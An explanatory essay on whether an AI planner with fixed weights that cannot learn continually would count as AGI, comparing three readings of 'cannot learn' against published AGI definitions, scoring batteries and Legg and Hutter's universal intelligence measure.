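# Does an AI that plans well from fixed knowledge but cannot learn count as AGI?

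## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do about as wide a range of intellectual work as a capable person. Published definitions differ on how wide the range must be and on whether the system must also be able to learn new things. Learning matters here because most AI systems in use today do their learning before release, and their internal settings stay the same afterwards. They can still search by generating possible answers or actions, comparing them and picking one. This search can solve problems that did not appear in the system's training. People disagree about whether that is enough for AGI if the system never learns anything new, partly because "cannot learn" can mean at least three different things.

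### Training, weights and forgetting

A neural network consists of many simple units, and each connection between them has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. Training begins with random weights and adjusts them step by step until the network gives useful outputs, so whatever the network has learned is stored in its weights. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, divides the life of an advanced model into a training phase and an execution phase, in which people send the model new inputs. The weights normally do not change during the execution phase. An opinion article in Mint, *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?*, explains that, as a result, neither the documents users supply nor the preferences they ask a model to remember become part of the model.

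A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, can read new material while in use. Its context is the text and other input it can read at a given moment. If a user types in the rules of an invented card game and two worked hands, the model can often play a third hand correctly, although none of its weights have changed. Researchers call this in-context learning. OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated it in 2020, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer. Google's later Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold about 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in its context, or about 25 novels. The model loses the rules of the card game when its context is cleared. A session is one continuous run, from an empty context until the context is cleared.

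Continual learning means gaining lasting knowledge or skill during use without losing too much of what was there before. Lawfare and Transformer use the term narrowly, for changes to what the model itself encodes. A broader definition includes any system that undergoes persistent updates during deployment. Those updates can be to its weights, stored notes, tools or scaffold (the program that repeatedly calls the model and passes it files). A chatbot that saves a note about a user's allergy meets the broad definition but not the narrow one, so two people can disagree about whether the same product learns continually.

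Updating the weights after release could be a remedy, but it runs into catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old knowledge. Many abilities share the same weights, so an adjustment that helps with a new task can ruin an old one. Researchers first saw this in very small networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer's explainer says it is no easier to avoid in large language models. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay by an AI researcher, argues instead that larger models with broad earlier training forget less. It also argues that these models pass through several very different stages of training, which could not work if each stage wiped out the one before. The essay cites networks whose performance on an old task collapsed even though their inner layers kept the information for it, so retraining the output layers restored the skill. The argument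 from training stages is good, but developers choose and mix the data for those stages, and a system that learned from whatever its users typed would not have that protection. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He has a stake in the claim, since he co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously.

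### How a system plans with a fixed model

A world model is a network that has learned to predict what will happen next, given a situation and an action. *LaLa-World* (2026), a paper on robot planning, gives the example of someone who wants to put a cup on a table without knocking anything over. The person imagines several ways of moving and picks the one that would leave the cup closest to the right spot. A fixed-model planner does this with a trained world model whose weights do not change in use. It proposes actions, predicts their results, scores the predictions and chooses an action.

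Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, built such a planner for a robot arm. One network learned from over a million hours of internet video to turn an image into a list of numbers that summarises the scene. Another learned from under 62 hours of robot video how that list changes when the arm moves. In use, neither network changes. The planner receives a camera image and a picture of the goal, and draws many short sequences of arm movements at random. For each sequence *a*, it predicts the summary P(*a*; *s*, *z*) that would result from the present arm position *s* and the present scene *z*. The score is the distance between this prediction and the summary *g* of the goal picture:

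E(*a*) = ‖P(*a*; *s*, *z*) − *g*‖₁

The bars mean the planner adds up the absolute differences, number by number, so a lower score is better. It keeps the best sequences, draws new ones near them and repeats this for several rounds. The arm then makes only the first movement of the resulting sequence, the camera takes a new image, and the procedure starts again.

Assran and colleagues tested this in two laboratories that were not in the training data. In three reaching tests, the planner brought the gripper within 4 centimetres of its target. To pick up an object and place it elsewhere, the planner needed more help from people, who supplied two intermediate pictures. It worked towards the first picture for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the final goal for 4, on a schedule fixed in advance.

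Language models can search too, over lines of reasoning or candidate programs instead of arm movements. François Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* likens a trained network to a static database and describes two ways to get more out of it when it is used, which he groups under "test-time adaptation": search looks through many possible solutions for the best one, while test-time training adjusts some of the weights on the examples in the problem. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, instead distinguishes reaching an unfamiliar solution from acquiring new competence, since a system that replans with unchanged knowledge may do the first without the second. That distinction is more useful here because a solution found by search is lost unless something stores it, and the next search must repeat all the work of finding it.

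A planner with a fixed model can fail for reasons other than missing knowledge. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) kept a trained world model and its planner the same and changed only the target, from the final goal to a nearer waypoint taken from recorded experience. Success rose on four control tasks, with the largest gains when the goal was far away. The paper also proves that a planner with perfect predictions and perfect short-range search can get stuck if it aims straight at the final goal. Some of what looks like an inability to learn may therefore be poor use of what the model already contains.

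### Three readings of "cannot learn"

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, represents a system's internal state at turn *t* of session *s* as *z*(*s*,*t*). This state includes everything inside the system that can affect its behaviour, including its weights, context and stored files. The system's response to an input *x* comes from a probability distribution p(· | *z*(*s*,*t*), *x*). The readings of the question differ in which parts of *z* can change.

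In the no-learning case, the state *z* stays at its starting value *z*(0,0) at every turn, so nothing the system observes changes how it behaves even a minute later. It can still react to its current input *x*. The robot-arm planner comes close to this. Its score depends on the current image, the arm's position and the goal, so a grasp that just failed matters only through what the camera now shows.

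In the no-carry-over case, the system adapts during a session to what has been added to its context. When the session ends, *z* goes back to its starting state. An ordinary chatbot without a memory feature works this way, so a user who explained a topic yesterday has to explain it again today.

In the note-keeping case, the weights stay fixed, but a store outside the model persists between sessions. Pacchiardi and colleagues place three kinds of system here: the memory features of chatbot apps, agents that edit files, and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up passages in an outside collection and adds them to its context. An agent is a system that acts on an environment, often through tools. Current agents that keep files mostly resemble this case. Transformer compares the arrangement to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on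 his body.

*Agent Plasticity* (2026) makes the note-keeping case into an experiment. Every episode begins with a fresh context, and only an inventory *I* of Python tools, written strategies and text notes carries over. After a round of practice, the same language model *M* proposes a revised inventory, I(t+1) = U_M(I(t), E(t)), where E(t) is the record of that practice, including errors and outcomes. The new version must pass automatic checks before it replaces the old one. Since the model's weights never change, any lasting improvement must come through the inventory.

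None of the three readings covers systems whose weights change during use. The word "frozen" causes some confusion because Pacchiardi and colleagues reserve it for the no-learning case, while Transformer applies it to the weights of any released model, including one with an elaborate memory.

Complaints about fixed weights often describe a system that keeps no notes. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes a coding assistant that makes the same mistake after a hundred corrections. *Continual Learning*, an essay from 2025, describes a home robot that cannot remember which plants it watered last week. A note in a file would probably fix either problem, but only if the system read the note and acted on it. *Physical AI*, a monograph, distinguishes "episodic adaptation", which solves the immediate difficulty and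 retains nothing, from "persistent capability expansion", which requires evidence that experience has lastingly extended what the system can do and that its valid older skills have survived. Keeping notes does not meet that standard by itself, although the monograph accepts that learning can be stored in memory.

### A delivery robot with a wrong map

Suppose a robot carries parcels every day from a depot to the same office. Its map gives a short route of 5 steps a 90% chance of being open. A detour, always open, takes 8 steps. In fact a new wall has closed the short route for good, and going to the wall, coming back and taking the detour costs 16 steps in all. From the map, the planner works out the expected cost of trying the short route first:

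0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 16 = 6.1 steps

Since 6.1 is less than 8, the robot sets off along the short route. This is the correct choice given the map, and a longer or cleverer search would lead to the same one, because the error is in the 90% figure.

In the no-carry-over case, the robot finds the wall, remembers it for the rest of the trip and arrives by the detour. The next morning, its map again gives the short route a 90% chance of being open. Over 30 days it travels 30 × 16 = 480 steps. A note-keeping robot records the wall on the first day and checks the record before each later trip, so it travels 16 + 29 × 8 = 248 steps. With a correct map from the start, the total would be 240, so the wrong map adds 8 steps once for the note-keeper and 8 steps every day for the other robot. A robot in the no-learning case may never arrive. It can respond to the wall while its camera faces it, but once it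 turns away, it again estimates a 90% chance that the short route is open, and the planner sends it back.

The note can be very simple. If *p* is the chance that the short route is open, trying it first takes an average of 5*p* + 16(1 − *p*) = 16 − 11*p* steps, which is shorter than the detour only when *p* is above 8/11, or about 73%. The planner switches to the detour if its estimate of *p* falls below that, and a stored sentence can lower the estimate just as a changed weight can.

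People could also repair the map from outside. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that deployed reinforcement learning should be continual, calls the common practice "train-then-fix". A fixed policy's performance declines until it is bad enough to trigger retraining, recovers, and then declines again. If engineers corrected the robot's map after 30 days, the robot would already have wasted 240 steps. The paper argues instead for an agent that decides for itself when and how to update.

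Notes suit this example because the missing knowledge is a single fact. If the floor had become slippery and the robot had to move differently, it would be much less clear what to write down. The number of notes is also a problem. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that a model cannot fit arbitrarily many of them into its context.

### The word and the ability

The question became pressing in 2025 and 2026, when systems became strong at long tasks, especially software work, even though their weights were fixed and retained nothing from one task to the next. Transformer traces the public argument to June 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed with him. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought the problem might be easier than it looked, and his colleague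 Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports that researchers often put continual learning first when they list what is missing for AGI. But Transformer also quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who held that models stuck at about their current level, without continual learning, could still transform the world.

Mowshowitz could be right about the effects of such models even if none of them deserved to be called AGI, because what the term means is a separate question from what a system can do. The monograph *Physical AI* counts the capacity to acquire new competence as part of generality, although it does not require every success to involve new learning. A system that could never acquire new competence would therefore fail that definition, however well it planned or scored on tests.

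To answer questions about ability, we have to measure which tasks a fixed-model planner can finish, how efficiently it finishes them, and how far notes can make up for its inability to learn. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* acknowledges that continual learning may not be necessary for any particular goal. A mathematician might learn a new field more efficiently than a language model does, and the model might still find new results in it. Two people can agree that the delivery robot needs 480 steps without notes and 248 with them, and still disagree about whether either robot is generally intelligent.

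## What definitions of AGI require

People who agree about what the delivery robot can do may still disagree about whether to call it AGI, because they define AGI differently. Some definitions explicitly mention learning, some mention only results, and two recent ones rely on sets of tests. A hypothetical fixed-model planner, far better than that robot, can help compare them. It knows as much as a well-read adult, plans at least as well as one, and differs from a person only in how much it can learn.

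### Definitions that mention learning

Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on war, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), quotes his definition. It covers systems that are at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, "can acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge", and could take a person's place in nearly any phase of operations.

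On the plain reading of Gubrud's definition, the no-learning case fails. He listed acquiring general knowledge beside manipulating it and reasoning with it, as things the system can do, so a machine in use should still be able to do all three, and this planner acquired knowledge only during training. The no-carry-over case is harder to place because Gubrud didn't say how long the knowledge has to last. A planner that takes in the rules of a new card game and plays well for an hour has acquired something. It would have more trouble with the last part of his definition, because many operations run for months, and a quartermaster who forgot every evening what had arrived that day would be of little use, however well he planned each morning.

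Shane Legg, who co-wrote the DeepMind paper, came up with the same term in 2001 without knowing that Gubrud had used it. He suggested it to Ben Goertzel, who made it the title of a 2007 book he edited with Pennachin. Goertzel and Pennachin wanted systems with some self-understanding and self-control that could solve a variety of complex problems in different contexts. They also wanted them to "learn to solve new problems that they didn't know about" when they were created.

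The word "learn" matters because a planner can solve a new problem without learning to solve it. A chess program with fixed weights can find the best move in a position that nobody has ever reached before, but if it stores nothing, it will be no quicker when the same position comes up again. Search would be enough if "learn to solve" meant only "manage to solve", but the second clause would then add very little, because Goertzel and Pennachin had already listed solving a variety of problems as a separate requirement.

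The no-learning case therefore also fails Goertzel and Pennachin's definition. Releasing a retrained model every few months does little to change this. The new model may know about problems that the old one did not, but its developers gathered the data and ran the training, whereas Goertzel and Pennachin ascribed the learning to the system. A planner in the no-carry-over case may meet the learning requirement, because it can learn to handle a new kind of problem within a session and they did not specify how long the learning must last.

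Seth Herd, who has studied how the brain performs complex cognition for more than two decades, defines AGI more strictly. His post *Real AGI* uses "Real" as an acronym for "Reasoning, Reflective Entities with Autonomy and Learning", where learning means continuous learning from ongoing experience. He argues that people can think about anything with some success, and that a machine could not think about topics missing from its training set unless it kept learning. This argument is incomplete as a case for lasting memory, because a language model can read about an unfamiliar topic in its context and then reason about it. The argument supports learning within a session but leaves open whether the system must retain anything afterward.

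Herd's second argument, which applies more directly to planners, is that a system that learns can keep the results of its slow reasoning and reason faster by using strategies it has learned. The ability to learn could save a lot of work for a fixed-model planner, which otherwise starts every search from nothing.

Herd counts at least four kinds of continuous learning in people and matches each to a counterpart in language-model agents. Working memory corresponds to the context window. Memory for particular events corresponds to stored text that the system can look up, which he considers a poor implementation. Gradual learning of facts and habits corresponds to changes in the weights during use, and learning from reward corresponds to further reinforcement learning after release. By his count, agents at the time of writing had "one and a fraction" of the four. The no-carry-over case has the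 first kind, and note-keeping adds part of the second. In a stricter draft in the discussion under the post, a model that accumulates context is "just using more extensive inputs to make better outputs". One commenter objected that the field already had too many definitions of AGI for another to help. Herd presented his as a definition for reference and did not claim that it captures what AGI really is.

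### Definitions by results

OpenAI's charter, which dates from 2018 according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), defines AGI without mentioning learning, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's page *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which does not mention learning either.

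A planner that never learns could satisfy the charter if enough paid work can be done without learning. That depends largely on whether "most" refers to tasks or whole jobs, which the charter does not specify. An accountant can prepare a tax return from a folder of documents in one sitting, but after some years also knows which client always forgets a receipt and which explanation the local tax office rejected last spring. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of paid work by value resembles the tax return and 40% depends on what workers have learned on the job. A planner that outperformed people at all of the first kind and failed at all of the second would meet the charter's definition if one counts tasks. If one counts whole jobs, it might fail at most of them, since few jobs consist only of the first kind of work.

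The words "highly autonomous" also count somewhat against the planner. If an employee has to brief it again every morning, or engineers have to retrain it whenever prices or regulations change, people are supplying part of what the job requires. OpenAI also gave no figure for how much help a system may receive and still be highly autonomous.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, reject economic definitions. They mention a press report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, and they reply that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. They call a system that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people "Replacement AI", and they allow that it could arrive before or after AGI, so on their account a machine could take over most human work and still lack general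 intelligence.

### Ten abilities, with storage at zero

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of cognitive abilities. Psychologists developed the theory over about a century by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Most major intelligence tests for individuals now follow it. The essay *Continual Learning* points out that the theory describes how test scores vary together but does not explain why the abilities exist or how they affect one another.

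The paper takes ten broad abilities from the theory and weights each at 10%. Only a system with a perfect score of 100% counts as AGI. The table shows the published scores for two OpenAI models and adds a hypothetical planner that is perfect at everything except storing new memories.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Planner, perfect except at storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% | 10% |
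| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% | 10% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% | 10% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% | 10% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% | 10% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% | 10% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% | 10% |
| Total | 27% | 57% | 90% |

Planning is part of on-the-spot reasoning and counts for 1% of the total score. One example problem is to plan a 14-day trip to three European cities, with a fixed number of days in each, a friend to meet in Bucharest on certain dates, and direct flights between only some of the cities. A system must score at least 90% on two published sets of planning problems to earn the 1%, which GPT-5 did. Storage counts for 10%, and GPT-5 scored zero on it.

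The storage tests measure whether a system keeps what it has taken in. Linking previously unrelated things counts for 4% of the total. Testers might introduce several invented people and, after 48 hours' worth of other experiences, ask which one is the botanist. They might teach the system a named cipher and later ask for a message in it, or give it a rule such as "always use the Oxford comma" and check a week later whether it still follows the rule without a reminder. Remembering the gist of stories, films and events counts for another 3%, and recalling lists, short sequences and designs exactly counts for the last 3%. Every storage test must take place in a new session, with external tools switched off.

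A planner in the no-carry-over case fails all of these tests, so it can reach at most 90%. A planner in the no-learning case scores lower. It would lose one more point on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a player works out an unstated sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong" and has to find a new rule when the old one changes without warning. Because its behaviour cannot change in response to feedback, it would keep making the same mistakes. It would also lose some of the points for working memory, because several of those tests present items one after another and then require an answer about an earlier one.

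Even 90% is a generous score for a planner that depends on search, because speed is one of the ten abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues remark that GPT-5 often takes a long time to answer in its "thinking" mode. A planner that gets its best answers by comparing thousands of possibilities may have to lose points for speed to gain them for reasoning.

Because AGI requires 100%, the weights don't affect whether a system qualifies. If storage were worth 2% instead of 10%, the planner would score 98% and still fall short, as would a system that scored 99% because it could learn everything but not plan. The weights only affect how close to AGI a system appears. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that other weights would be reasonable and that the total can mislead. Their example is almost exactly this planner, a system that scores 90% overall but zero on storage and would suffer from "a form of 'amnesia'"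 that severely limited it. They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

The strict threshold of 100% is also awkward. It requires mastery of every part of the battery, which is more than having a college degree, according to the paper. Many people with degrees would presumably lose a few points for mental arithmetic or musical judgment, and nobody would conclude that they lack general intelligence. Falling short of 100% is therefore weak evidence on its own that an AI lacks it. A zero on one broad ability is much stronger evidence, since a healthy adult would not get one.

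### Long contexts and look-up as substitutes

The note-keeping case depends on how one regards substitutes for memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call them "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength in one area to cover a weakness in another. One example is putting everything a system may need, such as all of a project's code, into a very long context, so that working memory serves as storage. They object that this is inefficient and expensive, that too much material can overload the model's attention, and that it does not extend to tasks that build up context over days or weeks.

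The other is to look passages up as needed, by retrieval-augmented generation. They argue that this hides two weaknesses. The model cannot reliably recall what is already in its weights, and it has no lasting memory of its own experiences that it can update. They accept that retrieval can work on private documents but don't consider it a substitute for an integrated memory. They suggest a small add-on module as a possible remedy, which would keep adjusting the model's weights as experience comes in.

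Cost, overload and poor performance over weeks are problems with particular systems that better engineering could remove. The ban on external tools comes from a decision about what to measure. Hendrycks and colleagues designed the battery to test each underlying ability, so that a system cannot pass by compensating for one it lacks. A note store that worked perfectly for a year would answer the practical objections but would still be off limits if it counted as an external tool. It is not quite clear whether it does, because their example of an external tool is internet search and they do not discuss a store that is a permanent part of the product.

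If they did allow such a store, a good note-keeper could probably earn most of the ten points. Nearly every storage test measures recall of something the system was told or shown, which saved text, pictures and recordings would supply. None of the tests measures whether a system becomes more skilful with practice. The essay *Continual Learning* argues that a system that reads and writes an outside memory well would make real progress on long-term storage, but that continual learning also requires the system to refine its internal representations and generalise from what it has stored. So the battery may be too strict in excluding outside memory, and it may also require too little of how a system uses what it remembers.

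### Counting a near-zero more heavily

Averaging ten scores lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another, which is how a planner with no storage reaches 90%. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed a different way to combine the same scores. Write each ability as a share of the human level, so that *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ lie between 0 and 1, and choose a number *p*. The combined score is

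AGI(*p*) = [(*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10]^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. With *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which a single low score can pull close to zero. The formula is undefined at *p* = 0, so the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores) takes its place. As *p* falls, weak abilities count for more. Fourati replaces any score of zero with one millionth to avoid dividing by zero.

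The planner with nine perfect scores and no storage has a geometric mean equal to the tenth root of one millionth, or about 25%, compared with an arithmetic mean of 90%. The next table shows the planner's results for five values of *p* beside those Fourati published for GPT-5.

| *p* | Planner, perfect except at storage | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary average) | 90% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 50% |
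| 0 (geometric mean) | 25% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 0.01% | 0% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0.001% | 0% |

(Fourati's average for GPT-5 is one point higher than the total that Hendrycks and colleagues give.)

No single value of *p* is obviously right, so Fourati takes the average over all values from −1 to 1:

AGI(AUC) = ½ ∫₋₁¹ AGI(*p*) d*p*

On the AUC ("area under the curve") measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. The hypothetical planner scores about 38%, so lacking one ability in ten lowers its score by more than 60 points, compared with 10 points under the ordinary average.

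Much of the 38% comes from the tiny number that stands in for zero. If the planner's storage rose from nothing to a hundredth of the human level, its ordinary average would rise from 90% to 90.1%, but its score on Fourati's measure would jump from about 38% to about 56%. Yet a system that could remember one item in a hundred would hardly be more useful. The measure is good for detecting a gap in a system's profile, but less good for judging how much the gap matters.

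Fourati argues for penalising imbalance because abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for instance, and learning needs durable storage. Part of the evidence is that people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. That pattern may not apply to machines, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that one such correlation, between on-the-spot reasoning and other mental tests, does not necessarily hold for AI systems. Fourati also points out that GPT-5's penalised score of 24% is closer than its average to the 10% and 18% that versions of the model scored on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Since the two scales measure different things, the agreement may be a coincidence. Measuring what share of all tasks a system with no storage fails would give a stronger argument.

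### Testing the whole system

Google DeepMind's first framework, *Levels of AGI* (2023), treats intelligence as a continuum with several dimensions. As Burnell and colleagues describe it, a system must be both highly capable and highly general, relative to human abilities, to count as AGI. On a continuous scale, a planner that cannot learn can be rated extremely capable and somewhat less general than a person, and need not simply pass or fail.

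The 2026 framework by Burnell and colleagues is more specific, dividing cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (of speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Planning comes under executive functions, the abilities that keep behaviour directed at a goal. Learning is a separate faculty that includes forming concepts, linking events that occur together, learning from rewards, learning by watching others, acquiring skills through practice, and learning languages. Good planning cannot make up for poor results in these abilities.

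Each system and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take a broad set of private tests. The system's score for a faculty is the percentage of those people it outperforms. Burnell and colleagues give no single number that marks AGI. They say that a system below the median person on even one faculty would probably struggle in some real situations, and that a system lagging behind people on any of the ten faculties "cannot match the generality of human intelligence".

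The framework is more favourable to note-keeping than the battery of Hendrycks and colleagues because Burnell and colleagues judge what a system accomplishes and leave open how it does so. They explain that terms such as "long-term memory" come from research on the brain and may not fit machines, so they want to measure how well a system keeps track of information over time. They would also test the system as a whole, "including any built-in tools or modules". If a planner comes with a file for recording what it has found out, the file would be tested as part of the system.

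Suppose testers teach a planner with fixed weights an invented filing procedure on Monday and give it documents to file on Friday. If it consults its notes and files the documents correctly, it has retained the procedure for four days, and its unchanged weights do not count against it. Burnell and colleagues distinguish failures of memory, where a system learns something and later loses it, from failures of learning, where it can recall old knowledge but cannot update it. By that distinction, a planner that learns the procedure on Monday but knows nothing about it on Friday fails at memory, while one whose behaviour never changed after Monday's lesson fails at learning.

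They acknowledge the main objection to testing whole systems, which is that the intelligence they attribute to a model will depend on the program around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system searches the internet for the date of a battle, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. Their partial answer is to give people in the comparison group the same tools. A note-keeping planner would then be compared with people who have notebooks, and it would have to use its notes at least as well as they do.

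That makes a pass possible but not certain. According to a footnote in the paper, many current systems learn only in training or within their context, and for truly robust behaviour they should also retain new knowledge and skills over time. The framework covers facts and procedures, which are easy to write down, as well as skills that come from practice, which may not be. Nobody can settle the matter by testing yet, because existing benchmarks lack good tests of learning, a gap that Burnell and colleagues list.

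### How researchers use the word

Published definitions do not always match the way researchers talk about AGI. George Musser interviewed several researchers in September 2026, after OpenAI suggested that its new model Astra might be AGI or close to it. His article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, shows how much they disagree.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI has existed for years. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser. He and Peter Norvig had already argued in a 2023 essay that the language models of the time qualified, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas separates how general a system is from how intelligent it is. A pocket calculator can be superhuman despite being narrow, and he counts the first large language models as general even though they were barely articulate. If those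 models were AGI, then AGI does not require lasting learning after release, and a far more capable planner with a fixed model would also qualify.

Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, another of the field's pioneers, does not think today's machines are general enough. He thinks a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the whole internet. It would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would be "learning much better than us and reasoning much better than us". His standard concerns how efficiently a system turns experience into ability, rather than whether it keeps what it learns. A planner that kept notes but had needed an internet's worth of text before release would still disappoint him. Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it only did things he could do himself, but faster. He thought it lacked a creative spark.

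A few conversations cannot establish how common each use is among researchers, but they show that the disagreement is older than the current models. They also show that it is not always about the facts, because Agüera y Arcas and Bach could accept the same description of a system and still disagree about whether it is general.

### Does a machine need a human kind of memory?

One might object that this focus on memory is too human-centred. People have to memorize most of what they know because looking things up is slow, but a machine that can search a million pages in a moment does not. Goertzel told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point", and one could say the same of the human way of remembering. Burnell and colleagues partly support the objection, writing that some aspects of human cognition are likely to be irrelevant to artificial systems.

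Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that people are the only existing example of general intelligence, so human abilities are the natural place to start. That justifies using the list of human abilities as a guide, but not insisting that a machine have each ability in its human form. A better reply is that a definition can require the result without specifying the mechanism. Someone who is taught a procedure on Monday can use it on Friday, and an employer does not care whether the person remembered it or looked it up in a notebook. A system that cannot do this by any means lacks an ability that almost every adult has.

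The objection is therefore a reasonable one against one rule, the ban on external tools in storage tests, and it helps only the note-keeping case. The other two cases have no store of any kind that their defenders could point to. Having a user paste last week's conversation into the context every morning would not help, because the user would then be doing the remembering.

A system that is allowed to use notes may pass a test by finding the right sentence without being able to apply it in a changed situation. A tester can check this by, for instance, giving the planner documents on Friday that don't quite fit Monday's procedure. A person who has understood the procedure can often adapt it. If the planner can do the same from its notes, the claim that it merely looks things up is much weaker.

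The table applies the definitions to the three cases, on the assumption that the planner equals a well-educated adult in everything except learning.

| Definition or use | No-learning case | No-carry-over case | Note-keeping case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud (1997) | Fails, if "acquire" refers to the system in use | Unclear: silent on how long knowledge must last | Probably passes |
| Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) | Fails | Unclear: silent on how long learning must last | Passes if its notes help it with new kinds of problem |
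| Herd's "real AGI" | Fails | Falls short: working memory only | Falls short: adds only a partial memory for events |
| OpenAI's charter | Silent on learning; passes only if it outperforms people at most paid work | Same test, easier to meet | Same test, easier still |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Fails, with less than 90% | Fails, with at most 90% | Fails if its notes count as an external tool; silent on a built-in store |
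| Fourati | Well short of 100% | About 38% at most | Depends on its storage score |
| Burnell and colleagues | Fails at learning | Fails at memory | Can pass, if it learns and remembers as well as people with the same tools |
| Agüera y Arcas's use of the word | Silent | Passes | Passes |

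## Formal arguments about learning, search and fixed programs

Several of the definitions above exclude a planner because it does not "learn", but none gives an exact test for learning. Mathematical theories of intelligence offer some candidates. They also lead to the awkward result that one can describe any system, even one whose weights change every second, as a single program that never changes.

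### Success across all environments

Shane Legg, one of the two people who came up with the term AGI, worked on a formal theory of intelligence with Marcus Hutter. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) reviews definitions by psychologists, condenses them into one phrase, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turns that phrase into a formula.

In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation *o* and a reward *r* between 0 and 1, and the agent answers with an action *a*. The record of everything so far, *o*₁*r*₁*a*₁*o*₂*r*₂*a*₂…, is the history. The agent, written π, is a rule that takes the history and gives a probability for each possible next action. The environment, μ, is a rule that takes the history and gives probabilities for the next observation and reward. The agent's universal intelligence,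 Υ, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect in environment μ. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ on a chosen reference computer. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment counts for 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one for about a millionth. Legg and Hutter justified this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

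Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, does very badly on this measure. It planned very well, but chess is a single environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue could do nothing useful in the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that records how much reward each action has produced after each observation, takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. Deep Blue was narrow as well as unable to learn, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of learning. But a planner that had a much broader model and could not learn would have the same trouble wherever its model was wrong, since nothing that happened there could change what it did next.

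Planning raises the score too. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. Over the first two turns, resting earns 1/32 + 1/64, or about 0.05, while climbing and then sliding earns 1/4. An agent that looks two turns ahead climbs, while one that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, apart from an occasional random climb.

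AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. At every turn it considers all the environments that fit its history so far, favours the simpler ones, works through every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It is a planner whose program never changes, and it improves only because its history grows. A fixed program can therefore reach the maximum intelligence on this measure, provided that it keeps its history.

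The three readings of "cannot learn" differ in how much of the history the rule π can use. In the no-learning case, π depends only on the latest input. In the no-carry-over case, it depends on everything since the session began. In the note-keeping case, it also depends on whatever the notes preserve from earlier sessions. Even a system that retrains its own weights after every turn follows a fixed rule, which is to run the training procedure on the history and then act. Every system has a program that never changes in this sense, so that cannot be what people mean by "it does not learn".

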